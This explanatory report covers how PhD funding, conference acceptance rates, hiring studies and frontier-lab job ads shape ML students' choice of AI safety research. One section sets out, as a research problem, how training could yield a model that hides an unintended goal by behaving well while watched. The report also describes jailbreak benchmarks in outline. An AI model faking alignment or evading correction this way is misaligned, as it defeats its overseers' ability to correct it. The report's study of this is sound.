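# Career incentives for machine learning PhD students and early-career academics who want to work on AI safety

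## How a research career in machine learning works, and where safety research fits

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies today's most capable AI systems, and researchers in the field usually train by doing a PhD. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system well behaved on unusual or hostile inputs) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

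A "safety-minded student" here means a PhD student who would choose a safety problem if the choice made no difference to their career. Like other PhD students, they still need papers, an advisor's approval, a finished thesis and a job, and any of those needs can favor one problem over another.

### From admission to thesis

A student who enters a computer science PhD program in the United States in September 2026 will spend the first year or two taking courses, preparing for a qualifying exam and starting research. After that, research fills most of the week. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys people who earn research doctorates at US universities. Its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* reports that people who finished in computer science in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral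 program. At that pace, the student would graduate in the middle of 2032. The median was 6.8 years when counted from first entry to graduate school, which for many students means an earlier master's degree. Both figures leave out people who quit.

In most of Europe the PhD is shorter, typically three to four years, because students normally arrive with a master's degree and begin research immediately. Many are university employees on fixed-term contracts, so the end of the contract acts as a deadline.

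The advisor is the professor who supervises the thesis. Advisors suggest problems or approve the ones students bring, edit the papers, and write recommendation letters that partly determine the student's next job. In the United States, they often also pay the student. A student can change advisors, but the new one must have room for another student, be interested in the subject, and usually have funding.

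Computing PhD students at US universities seldom pay full tuition (87.3% of 2024 computer science PhD graduates had some of it waived), and most live on a stipend. The stipend has three main sources. A teaching assistantship pays the student to grade and run classes, which takes time but doesn't restrict the thesis topic. A research assistantship is paid from the advisor's grant, usually in return for work on that grant's subject. A portable fellowship is awarded to the student, who keeps it even after changing topic or advisor. The table below, from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, shows the main sources of support for people who finished computing doctorates in 2024.

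| Main source of support | All | US citizens and permanent residents | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship or traineeship | 57.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Teaching assistantship | 15.9% | 10.4% | 19.3% |
| Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | 14.9% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Own resources | 7.5% | 14.8% | 2.7% |
| Employer or other | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The fellowship row also includes scholarships that a student would lose by leaving a department, so the share whose main support was portable is at most 14.9%. International students, who are the majority of computing PhDs in the United States, have fellowships about half as often as Americans do and rely more on advisors' grants. In mathematics, by contrast, 63.1% of graduates were supported mainly by teaching and only 15.8% by research assistantships. A computing student on a grant is more exposed to topic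 lock-in, where a student cannot change subject without losing pay, supervision or accumulated work.

NCSES defines a research doctorate as a degree that requires "an original intellectual contribution" in a dissertation or an equivalent final project. The definition does not require publication or a set number of papers. Custom is stricter than this formal requirement, since a machine learning thesis is commonly a handful of related papers with an introduction, and a committee finds it easier to approve chapters that have already passed peer review.

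### Why conferences count for more than journals

Machine learning researchers usually publish at conferences, while researchers in most other sciences publish in journals. The top conferences, each held once a year, are chiefly NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers submit full papers by a fixed deadline, other researchers review them, and decisions arrive some months later, often in time to send a rejected paper to the next conference.

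NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *NeurIPS 2026*, a guide by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) for the cloud computing company Nebius, puts the 2026 main tracks at 7,896 papers for NeurIPS, 6,352 for ICML and 5,355 for ICLR.

Machine learning also has journals, which review papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers for presentation at that year's meeting, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, partly to increase their visibility. This suggests that even a paper that has passed a journal's review gains readers from a poster at the conference.

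Rankings reinforce the habit. CSRankings, a website aimed mainly at people choosing a graduate school, ranks computer science departments by how much their professors publish at a few very selective conferences in each area. CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions* defends this method partly by arguing that faculty already aim for those venues. An article in *Science* or *Nature* adds nothing to a department's score, because the bibliographic database the site uses does not index general science journals. The site divides credit for a paper equally among its authors, but the order of names matters a great deal to students. In machine learning, being listed first signals that the student made the main contribution, and students plan their years around getting several first-author papers, whatever the measured value of those papers to employers turns out to be.

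### The first job

Most computing PhDs leave academia. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives 2023 figures for 2,037 new PhD graduates in computer and information sciences who reported their plans. Of these, 16.0% had a definite postdoc or other further training and 62.0% had a definite job. Among those with jobs, 69.5% were going to industry, 22.3% to academic posts, 3.3% to non-profits and 2.9% to government. Only 62.1% of the academic posts were on the tenure track. About 175 people, roughly one in twelve of those who reported their plans, therefore went straight from a PhD to a tenure-track job. Others get one later, after a postdoc.

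The proportions change from year to year. NCSES found that the postdoc share of definite commitments in computing rose by 6 to 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. For 2025, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which surveys North American departments, reported that 61.7% of US doctoral graduates with a known outcome went into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% into government. Departments did not know the outcomes of 578 of the 2,093 graduates. AI and machine learning was the largest specialty. Neither survey separates safety jobs from other jobs, or the companies that train the most capable models from the rest of industry, so the figures describe the overall job market but give little information about the part a safety-minded student may want to enter.

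Each kind of employer looks for something different. A postdoc is a temporary research post, usually under a professor who wants a record of good papers and skills that fit an existing project. A tenure-track job is a professorship with a trial period of several years that ends in a permanent post or dismissal. Hiring committees look for papers, strong recommendation letters and a research program that the candidate can lead independently and that will later attract students and grants. Company research groups vary more, since some hire on publications much as a university would, while others care mostly about whether the person can build things the company will use.

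Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their safety teams work on the labs' own models and generally want people who can code and run experiments on large systems. Non-profit research groups tend to be small and look for people already committed to their particular agenda. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise officials. They need people with technical skills similar to those the labs want, and some willingness to explain results to non-researchers. The National Academies point out that foreign graduates cannot take US government jobs that require citizenship.

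The National Academies report that median salaries for research positions in computing in 2023 were $170,000 in industry, $130,000 in government and $110,000 in academia, where the figure covers nine months of the year. They also cite earlier work suggesting that students who prefer academia care more about autonomy and fundamental research, while those who prefer industry care more about money. Safety-minded students may not fit either description well, because someone who wants to work on one particular danger could reasonably take whichever job allows it.

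### Three safety projects and their chances at a conference

"Safety research" covers very different kinds of work, and the differences matter once a student has to publish. A student might, for example, be choosing among a jailbreak benchmark, an interpretability study and a conceptual analysis of deception.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. To build a jailbreak benchmark, a student collects a few hundred harmful requests and the known attacks, then runs every attack on a range of models. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer gave real help or only seemed to. The student also has to check the grader, since a lenient one makes attacks look more successful than they are. The result is a table showing how often each attack succeeded against each model, along with data that other researchers can use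 to test future models.

Building a benchmark is the easiest of the three to turn into a conference paper. It yields a clear product and numerical results, and NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, with its own guidelines for reviewers. The student still has to persuade reviewers that the benchmark measures something earlier ones missed.

In the interpretability study, the student might look inside a single language model to find out how it recognizes a harmful request. As text passes through the model, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. The student records activations for several hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones, and looks for a pattern that separates the two groups. The student then tests whether the pattern affects the model's behavior. Deleting it should make the model start answering requests it used to refuse, and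 adding it to a harmless request should make the model refuse. If deleting a random pattern of the same size has just as much effect, the explanation is wrong.

Work like this suits the main track of a top conference because it tests a hypothesis by experiment. The risk is that months of work may turn up no pattern, or one that holds only in one small model. For 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a main-track submission as negative results, so a failed explanation has a category, but a student with a thesis to finish would still rather have a positive result.

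The conceptual analysis is about how training could produce a deceptive model. The basic training procedure adjusts a model according to its outputs, without checking why the model produced them. Suppose a model has acquired a goal its developers did not intend. Suppose also that it can detect when it is in training and predict that bad outputs would lead the developers to change it. Producing good outputs would then protect that goal from correction. Training would reinforce those outputs, and the model would look well behaved to its developers until it reached a situation in which nobody could correct it. The student's job is to state each assumption exactly, ask which kinds of training make it more or less plausible, and work out what observation would distinguish such a model from an honest one. The result is a set of definitions and an argument, with no table of scores.

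That is much harder to place. The student could submit it to the NeurIPS main track as a "Concept & Feasibility" paper, a type meant for highly novel ideas whose scope goes beyond what a single paper can validate (NeurIPS, 2026). The description fits rather well, but the reviewing guidelines set a high bar for significance and originality. If the student can turn part of the argument into theorems, they could submit the paper as theory instead.

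The other route is a position paper. In the first year of its position track, NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered, about 8%, or a third of the main track's rate. The organizers chose to accept few papers so that each would get more attention, so the low rate does not show that reviewers disliked position papers in general. For the following year, NeurIPS (2026) planned to bring acceptance rates closer to those of other tracks and stated more clearly that authors should support their positions with evidence. The track received 969 submissions that year. In a preliminary check by NeurIPS, a text detector flagged 273 of them as containing AI-generated material throughout, and Sokolov and Kogan report that the organizers rejected 178 without full review after screening for AI text.

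An account of how deception could arise also fits poorly in a position paper track. It explains a mechanism, whereas NeurIPS's call describes a position paper as arguing for a view about what should be done, and ICML describes its position track in much the same way. To fit the format, the student has to add a recommendation, perhaps that labs should run a particular test during training, and the recommendation can become the paper's main focus. The student can instead post the analysis on a site such as the Alignment Forum. Safety researchers will read it there, but a hiring committee probably won't count it.

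None of these acceptance rates is specific to safety papers, and a brilliant conceptual paper is more likely to be accepted than a dull benchmark. But the rates still give a safety-minded student who thinks the deception analysis is the most valuable of the three a reason to pick one of the others, or to add an experiment that the argument doesn't need. Advisors, grants, deadlines and employers may add reasons for or against choosing it. At which points does the career system change such a student's choice of problem?

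## What a conference paper is worth to an employer

Employers can't directly observe a new PhD graduate's research ability, so many judge by the graduate's publications. If publications help graduates get jobs, a student who wants to work on AI safety has a reason to prefer problems that are likely to lead to a top conference paper. The strength of that reason depends on how much one more paper improves the student's chances of being hired, and by which employers.

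The most detailed evidence comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which follows about 150,000 people who published at least one computer science paper between 2000 and 2023. The economists collected papers from 89 conferences, including all those that CSRankings uses, and matched the authors to job histories on a professional networking site. Just over half of these people reported a PhD, and about 45% had lived or worked in the United States.

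Three years after finishing their PhDs, 26% of 2005 graduates were on the tenure track and 5% worked at a "top firm", which Miserocchi and colleagues define as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 highest-ranked departments, so weaker researchers settling for industry can't explain the trend.

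Miserocchi and colleagues then related each person's first job to the papers they had published before graduating, controlling for sex, race, year of graduation and university. Among PhD graduates, each additional AI conference paper was associated with a chance of starting at a top firm that was 0.7 percentage points higher, or about a tenth of the 7.6% average. If the relationship is linear, a student who graduates with five AI papers instead of two is about 2 points more likely to start at a top firm. Each additional paper was also associated with a 1-point higher chance of a research scientist job and a 0.7-point lower chance of an engineering job.

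That is a correlation, and it could arise without any employer reading a paper. Students who already want to work at Google may aim for AI conferences, and a student who writes five papers may also be a better programmer or have a better-connected advisor.

### Accepted and rejected authors at ICLR

Ideally, researchers would publish papers at random and see who got hired. ICLR offers a rough substitute because it makes every submission, reviewer score and decision public, even for rejected papers.

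Three or four reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". In the years studied, ICLR accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, it accepted some papers and rejected others with similar scores, often depending on which editor handled them. Miserocchi and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, in which a second committee rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Publication therefore depends partly on luck, which is unrelated to an author's talent or career plans.

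The comparison starts with about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and did not work at a top firm the year before. Simply comparing accepted and rejected authors would be misleading, because accepted papers most often scored about 6.3 and rejected ones 4.0, and accepted authors were more likely to have worked at a top firm earlier in their careers.

To correct for this, Miserocchi and colleagues estimated the probability *p* that ICLR would have accepted each rejected author's paper, given the characteristics of the paper and author. They then weighted each rejected author by *p*/(1 − *p*). A rejected student with *p* = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, while one with *p* = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, so near misses dominate the comparison group. The researchers chose the probabilities so that the accepted authors and the weighted rejected authors had identical averages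 on the most common and the lowest reviewer score, the number of coauthors, age, sex, education and earlier jobs.

The last step is to compare changes over time. If 10% of accepted authors had moved to a top firm two years later, against 6% of the reweighted rejected authors, the estimated effect of acceptance would be 4 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the groups. It assumes that authors with similar records would have had similar careers without the decision.

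By this method, acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the effect grew from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later. The table gives the average effect over the whole period after the conference.

| Author's position the year before | Rise in chance of working at a top firm (points) | Standard error |
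|---|---|---|
| Anywhere outside the top firms | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Student or postdoc | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Other company | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Other academic job | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The estimate for students and postdocs is based on 3,082 people and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to about 10 points. A separate analysis paired each of 1,263 accepted authors with a similar rejected one and gave noisier results of about the same size. Accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to list a full-time job online, so more complete profiles don't explain the gap.

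Some of the benefit may come from attending the conference. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to recruit. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point. Acceptance had no such effect for companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after, which suggests that meeting recruiters in person helps.

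### How far the ICLR result reaches

The comparison comes much closer to measuring a causal effect than the simple correlation does, but even after reweighting, accepted papers scored an average of 0.38 points higher than rejected ones on the 10-point scale. An editor may also have seen merits that the scores missed, and an employer may later have seen the same merits. On the other hand, many authors submit a rejected paper to the next conference, so the study measures the value of getting into ICLR at the first attempt. Never publishing the paper anywhere could hurt its author's job prospects more.

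The study's bigger limits are the people and period it covers. The authors in the study first submitted between 2017 and 2020, and "large language model" first appeared among the keywords of AI papers in 2022. The six top firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so a student who left for either one counts as not having moved to a top firm. The study doesn't separate Google DeepMind from the rest of Alphabet. It also doesn't separate papers by subject within AI, so it can't show whether a robustness paper earned its author as much as one on image recognition. The safety teams of frontier labs also have their own hiring methods.

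Even so, the numbers allow a rough estimate of how much one choice of project affects a student's job prospects. Suppose a student can choose between a project with a 25% chance of acceptance at a top conference and one with an 8% chance, roughly the 2025 NeurIPS acceptance rates for main-track and position papers. The difference is 17 percentage points. If an acceptance raises the chance of a job at a top firm by 5.7 percentage points, choosing the safer project raises it by about 1 point. With the largest estimate, 9.4 points, the gain is 1.6 points. That seems a weak reason to drop a problem the student thinks is more important. But a student makes such a choice several times during a PhD, and the same papers also count towards the thesis and academic jobs.

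Five years after joining a top firm, researchers published 46% fewer AI papers a year than they would have if they had followed the path of colleagues who entered the tenure track. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves remove about 1,050 AI papers a year from the public record, though they warn that people may publish unusually many papers just before moving. Pay helps explain why researchers still go. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (and money) is all you need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records and found that the best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

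It is less clear whether the work gets worse. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms became somewhat more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, but less likely to write one in other areas of computer science.

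### Why a public record matters

A hiring manager might value a paper for its result or for what it shows about its author. US patent law helps to separate these two reasons because a patent application normally stays secret for 18 months. During that time, a company may know that one of its researchers has done something valuable, while other companies see only the paper.

Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, used this delay to study more than 40,000 computer science PhD graduates from 60 leading US departments. About 24% of papers by industry authors matched a patent application from around the same time, and those papers drew more citations than the rest. Outside the six top firms, researchers with a new paper but no matching patent were 51% (1.8 percentage points) more likely to move to a top firm within a year than similar coworkers with no paper.

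At first, authors whose papers had a matching patent changed jobs less often than authors with only a paper. But over three years, once the applications had become public, they were 1.3 percentage points (35%) more likely to reach a top firm. Publication of the applications at month 18 changed only what other employers could find out about the researchers, so the delay is good evidence that employers use published work to judge people. In a later summary, Wu puts the effect of a paper higher, at double the chance of moving to a top firm. Since the figure differs so much between versions, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

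Most of these researchers already had jobs, but the reasoning applies to students as well. A student who spends a summer testing a company's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement may do excellent safety work that no other employer sees. Those employers then have to rely on the supervisor's recommendation instead of a paper.

### Hiring professors

Universities also look at papers, but there is less evidence on how they weigh them. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, an extra AI paper before the PhD did not raise the chance of starting on the tenure track, which averaged 13.2%. The estimated effect was −0.08 percentage points, too close to zero to mean much. An extra paper in another area of computer science raised the chance by 0.2 percentage points.

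The figures show where people went, which depends on the offers they accepted as well as the offers they received, so they don't establish that hiring committees ignore AI papers. A student with several AI papers might be a strong candidate for a professorship and still choose Google.

The ICLR comparison gives some evidence that universities do respond to conference papers. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised women's chance of a tenure-track job by about 4 percentage points in the year of the conference and about 7 over the next two years. It had no lasting effect on their chance of joining a top firm. For men, acceptance had a large effect on joining a top firm but none on getting a tenure-track job. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities were trying to hire more women at the time, which would make a newly published woman especially attractive. The estimates for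 women come from only 728 people.

No fixed number of papers secures a machine learning professorship. PhD graduates who went straight to the tenure track had published an average of 0.55 papers at AI conferences and 1.18 at other computer science conferences before graduating. Those who went to top firms had averaged 1.62 at AI conferences and 1.94 at others. These averages cover all of computer science, in many countries, over about two decades, so they surely understate how much today's new AI professors have published. Recent figures for that group alone are lacking.

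The prestige of a candidate's PhD department matters too. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, modeled the hiring of 2,659 professors at 205 North American departments. The strongest influences on who was hired where were the candidate's publication output and the prestige of their PhD department relative to the hiring department. Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, found that a quarter of institutions had trained between 71% and 86% of tenure-track professors in the three fields they studied, which included computer science. Both studies predate the current boom in AI. Students can't easily change departments after the first year or two, so papers are the part of their application they can still improve. This gives students at less famous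 universities more reason than students at Stanford or MIT to choose publishable problems.

Departments also have a reason to want candidates who publish at the top conferences, since those papers raise a department's place in CSRankings. The site splits credit for a paper equally among its authors, so a professor with one single-author paper gets as much credit as a professor with five papers that each have five authors. Hiring committees look at a candidate's papers in much more detail, and it is unknown how many of them pay attention to the site.

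### When papers become cheap to produce

All of these estimates come from years when a conference paper took months of skilled work. AI can now do much of that work, and submissions have surged. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the cycle before. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives as many in 19. As reviewers become overloaded, their decisions get noisier, which gives people a reason to submit careless papers in the hope of getting lucky.

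In some months, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* now rejects two thirds of its submissions without full review. Reiter, who helps edit the journal, writes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026) that one reason is that some new submissions come from people trying to lengthen their CVs.

In an extreme case from 2025, a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley claimed 113 AI papers in one year. According to Futurism, many of the coauthors were high school and college students who had each paid $3,325 for the graduate's 12-week online course, in which they were expected to submit work to AI conferences. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, objected, "I can't carefully read 100 technical papers a year." A long list of papers can reveal little about what one person contributed, which is why first authorship carries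 so much weight. The case is not evidence that AI wrote the papers.

A person can also be listed as an author without understanding the work. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's chief editors, picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and asked their authors to talk about them. Authors turned up for seven of the ten. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, says that for three papers the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for. Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the result doesn't show how common such authors are among accepted papers.

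A report found more than 100 citations invented by AI in papers NeurIPS had accepted (covered in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). A false citation suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked the references, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

Peer review still filters papers to some extent. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who was also serving as a reviewer. ICLR says that many of these papers clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, though many were excellent. It rejected a quarter of this group without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. NeurIPS's rules for position papers require that humans substantially write the final text and that authors state how they used AI. Such rules could reduce machine-written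 prose, but an author can follow them and still not understand the experiments.

### Could careful review collapse?

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether careful reviewing can survive. Authors in the model do either exploratory research or research designed to win acceptance. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or judge it by signs of quality that are easy to spot, such as whether it looks complete. Each group gradually shifts towards whichever approach is currently rewarded more.

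For authors, the advantage of acceptance-seeking research over exploration is α + β*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial. In the model, α is negative and β is positive, so exploration is better for authors when every reviewer is careful, and acceptance-seeking research is better once *y* exceeds −α/β. If α were −0.2 and β were 0.5, for example, that threshold would be 40%. Reviewers face a similar threshold, because receiving more acceptance-seeking papers increases both their workload and the time they save by skimming.

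The model has two stable outcomes. If both shares start below their tipping points, careful review and exploratory research reinforce each other. If both start above, the field settles into skimming and box-ticking, and no one can change that alone, because a careful reviewer does more work for little reward and an author who explores meets reviewers who don't notice. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning, with illustrative numbers, and do not claim that any conference has tipped. If one did, a jailbreak benchmark would probably do well, but the conceptual analysis of deception would suffer most of the three projects described earlier, since it has no table of scores for a hurried reviewer to check.

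### What employers could do instead

If review becomes a weaker filter, employers will have to rely more on other evidence. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model this kind of hiring, mainly with mathematics and the theoretical sciences in mind. Applicants can either study their field deeply or study it shallowly and use AI to produce papers. The most talented applicants produce many papers either way. Those of medium talent produce many only if they choose shallow study and AI. A third group has few papers and little understanding whichever they choose. The employer sees each applicant's list of papers and the result of a test, such as an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass the test, and those who don't fail it with probability τ.

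Whether applicants study deeply depends heavily on how much the employer values papers for their own sake. If the employer would rather hire someone with only a long list of papers than leave the job empty, it hires everyone who has such a list, including those who fail the test. Deep study then gains applicants nothing, so they stop doing it, however accurate the test is.

The test can matter if the employer hires only applicants who have many papers and also pass it. A talented applicant who studies deeply is certain to get the job, which is worth *W*, but spends extra effort δ. One who studies shallowly avoids that effort and passes with probability 1 − τ. Deep study is the better choice when *W* − δ is at least (1 − τ)*W*, which means τ*W* is at least δ. In Pal and Park's example, 30% of applicants are talented, 50% are medium, and the test catches 90% of those who lack understanding.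 About 86% of the people hired then understand their field. The rest are medium applicants who used AI and passed by luck.

A student who spends years on one hard safety problem may end up with few papers. In the model, such an applicant gets hired only if employers will take people who pass the test despite having few papers. With the example numbers, an employer will do so only if it values understanding at least 4% more than leaving the job empty, because a few of those who pass will have been lucky.

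Even an employer who values understanding highly may not get it. If every applicant studies shallowly, anyone who passes the test was lucky, so the employer learns nothing from a pass and hires nobody. An applicant who studied deeply would look the same as the lucky ones and would not be hired either. Pal and Park's simulations often end this way, especially when the test is inaccurate. In the model, employers can also come to distrust long lists of papers so much that they hire only people with short ones, and the most talented applicants, who can't help producing many papers, give up on deep study.

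The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that using AI always prevents understanding, which is false of a student who uses it to run more experiments and then studies the results. Pal and Park also did not fit the model to hiring data. Galdin and Silbert (2025) did study real hiring, but in a different market, using job applications by freelancers on an online platform. According to Pal and Park, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers get worse at identifying the most able workers when AI makes written applications uninformative. The effect on research hiring may well be smaller, because a working experiment is much harder to fake than a cover letter.

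A working group in theoretical computer science has proposed that hiring committees read at most three works per applicant and hold "chalk talks", in which candidates explain their work at a blackboard and answer questions. In Pal and Park's model, the limit reduces the reward for volume and the talk makes the test more accurate. Both changes would favor a student with one deep result over a student with ten thin ones. But the model implies that a strict test changes how people study only if they know about it in advance. A student who starts a PhD in 2026 and expects to apply for jobs in 2032 has to guess how employers will judge candidates by then, and most of the available evidence still shows employers rewarding papers.

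## How the safety teams of frontier labs choose whom to hire

The ICLR comparison doesn't single out safety jobs. Most public information about how frontier labs' safety teams hire comes from the labs' own careers pages and job advertisements.

Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no earlier experience of machine learning. It advises applicants to put any interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. It also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, since they tend to do better in the interviews that way and engineers are authors on all of the company's papers, often first authors.

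The two halves may overlap, since a physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a model would belong to both. The figures therefore don't mean that half the staff arrived without research training. They also cover all technical staff, with no separate count for the safety teams.

The share of a lab's staff with PhDs doesn't show how much a PhD helps an applicant unless we also know how many applicants had one. Suppose a lab hires ten people with PhDs and ten without from 1,000 applicants, so half of the new staff have PhDs. If 200 of the applicants had PhDs, the lab hired 5% of them and 1.25% of the others. If 800 had PhDs, those rates would be reversed. Anthropic gives no figure for how many of its staff have written papers.

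### What the advertisements ask for

Job advertisements are specific enough to compare safety posts with other research posts at the same lab. Anthropic has advertised two kinds of alignment job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*. It has also advertised a job outside safety, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, on the team that handles the first and largest stage of training a model.

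OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and *Researcher, Alignment Science* are safety posts. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* is for work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and its *Research Scientist* is a general advertisement for all teams. At Google DeepMind, the closest comparable pair is *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026).

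| Post | Degree | Publications | Engineering | Interest in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety posts** | | | | |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | A plus | Significant experience | Some familiarity with safety research |
| Anthropic, Alignment Finetuning | Master's, PhD or equivalent experience | A plus | Strong programming | Alignment background a plus |
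| OpenAI, Alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience | Not mentioned | Strong, on large systems | Deep understanding of alignment methods |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excellent | Motivated by progress on alignment |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Not mentioned | Three years in software or machine learning | Safety research a plus |
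| **Other posts** | | | | |
| Anthropic, Pre-training | Master's or PhD | Not mentioned | Record of building complex systems | Care about effects on society |
| OpenAI, RL/Reasoning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proficient at coding | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, all teams | Not mentioned | First-author papers or projects | Fast implementations a plus | Interest in AI's effects a plus |
| Google DeepMind, reinforcement learning scientist | PhD or equivalent experience | Required | Two years in research code | Not a minimum requirement |

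Some of these requirements are less strict than they appear. Anthropic's pre-training advertisement lists an advanced degree among the qualifications, but further down it gives the company's usual minimum of a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Anthropic states that candidates for Alignment Science need no formal credentials, and its advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* still included that wording on June 30, 2026. The finetuning advertisement is older, from when Anthropic had filled that team's places for 2025 and was collecting names for later openings.

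The safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly from the labs' other teams in wanting candidates who know something about alignment or have a reason to care about it. The other teams treat an interest in AI's effects as optional or ask for it only in general terms. Hardly any job at either lab, in safety or elsewhere, requires papers. Degree requirements vary, but not consistently by subject. OpenAI wants a PhD or equivalent research experience for Alignment but names no degree for reinforcement learning.

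At Google DeepMind, publication requirements seem to depend more on whether a job is for a scientist or an engineer than on whether it is in safety. Its safety engineer post does not require publications, but its reinforcement learning scientist post does. The *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* post, a job making the company's Gemini models safer, also requires at least one publication at a conference or in a journal, along with a PhD or equivalent experience and six years of work in machine learning. In another advertisement for a research scientist, Google DeepMind required a PhD and a strong publication record at top conferences.

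OpenAI accepts more kinds of evidence of research ability, even from senior candidates. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, it wants at least four years of experience in safety, security or a related field and a strong research record, which can consist of publications, open-source projects or important work inside a company. A PhD is welcome but not necessary. *Research Scientist, PhD*, a role for new graduates, has a similar list, with first-author papers first, followed by open-source projects and other significant technical contributions. Undergraduates can qualify without any of these by doing well in elite competitions, the main qualification for the early-career group that OpenAI advertised in *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026).

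A student doesn't seem to give up salary by joining a safety team. Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year for Alignment Science, compared with $340,000 to $425,000 for pre-training. OpenAI offers $295,000 to $500,000 for Alignment and $295,000 to $445,000 for reinforcement learning. All four posts also come with equity.

The work described in the safety advertisements is almost entirely experimental. One of Anthropic's sample projects for Alignment Science is to build tools that measure how well new jailbreaks work, so a student who has made a jailbreak benchmark has already done a small version of the job. The student with the conceptual analysis of deception will have a harder time getting hired. The best fit may be Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. The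 team's research depends unusually heavily on conceptual arguments about future systems, according to *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring*, but even its researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers. The student would have a better chance after turning the analysis into an experiment, such as a test that gives a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved.

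### From application to offer

The same team gives the most detailed public account of its hiring process. Applicants send a CV, preferably with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job. Those who pass have a short screening interview, designed so that long practice gives little advantage. A fairly small number then do about four remote interviews on different topics, and a very small number of those meet particular groups within the team. The process usually takes at least two months.

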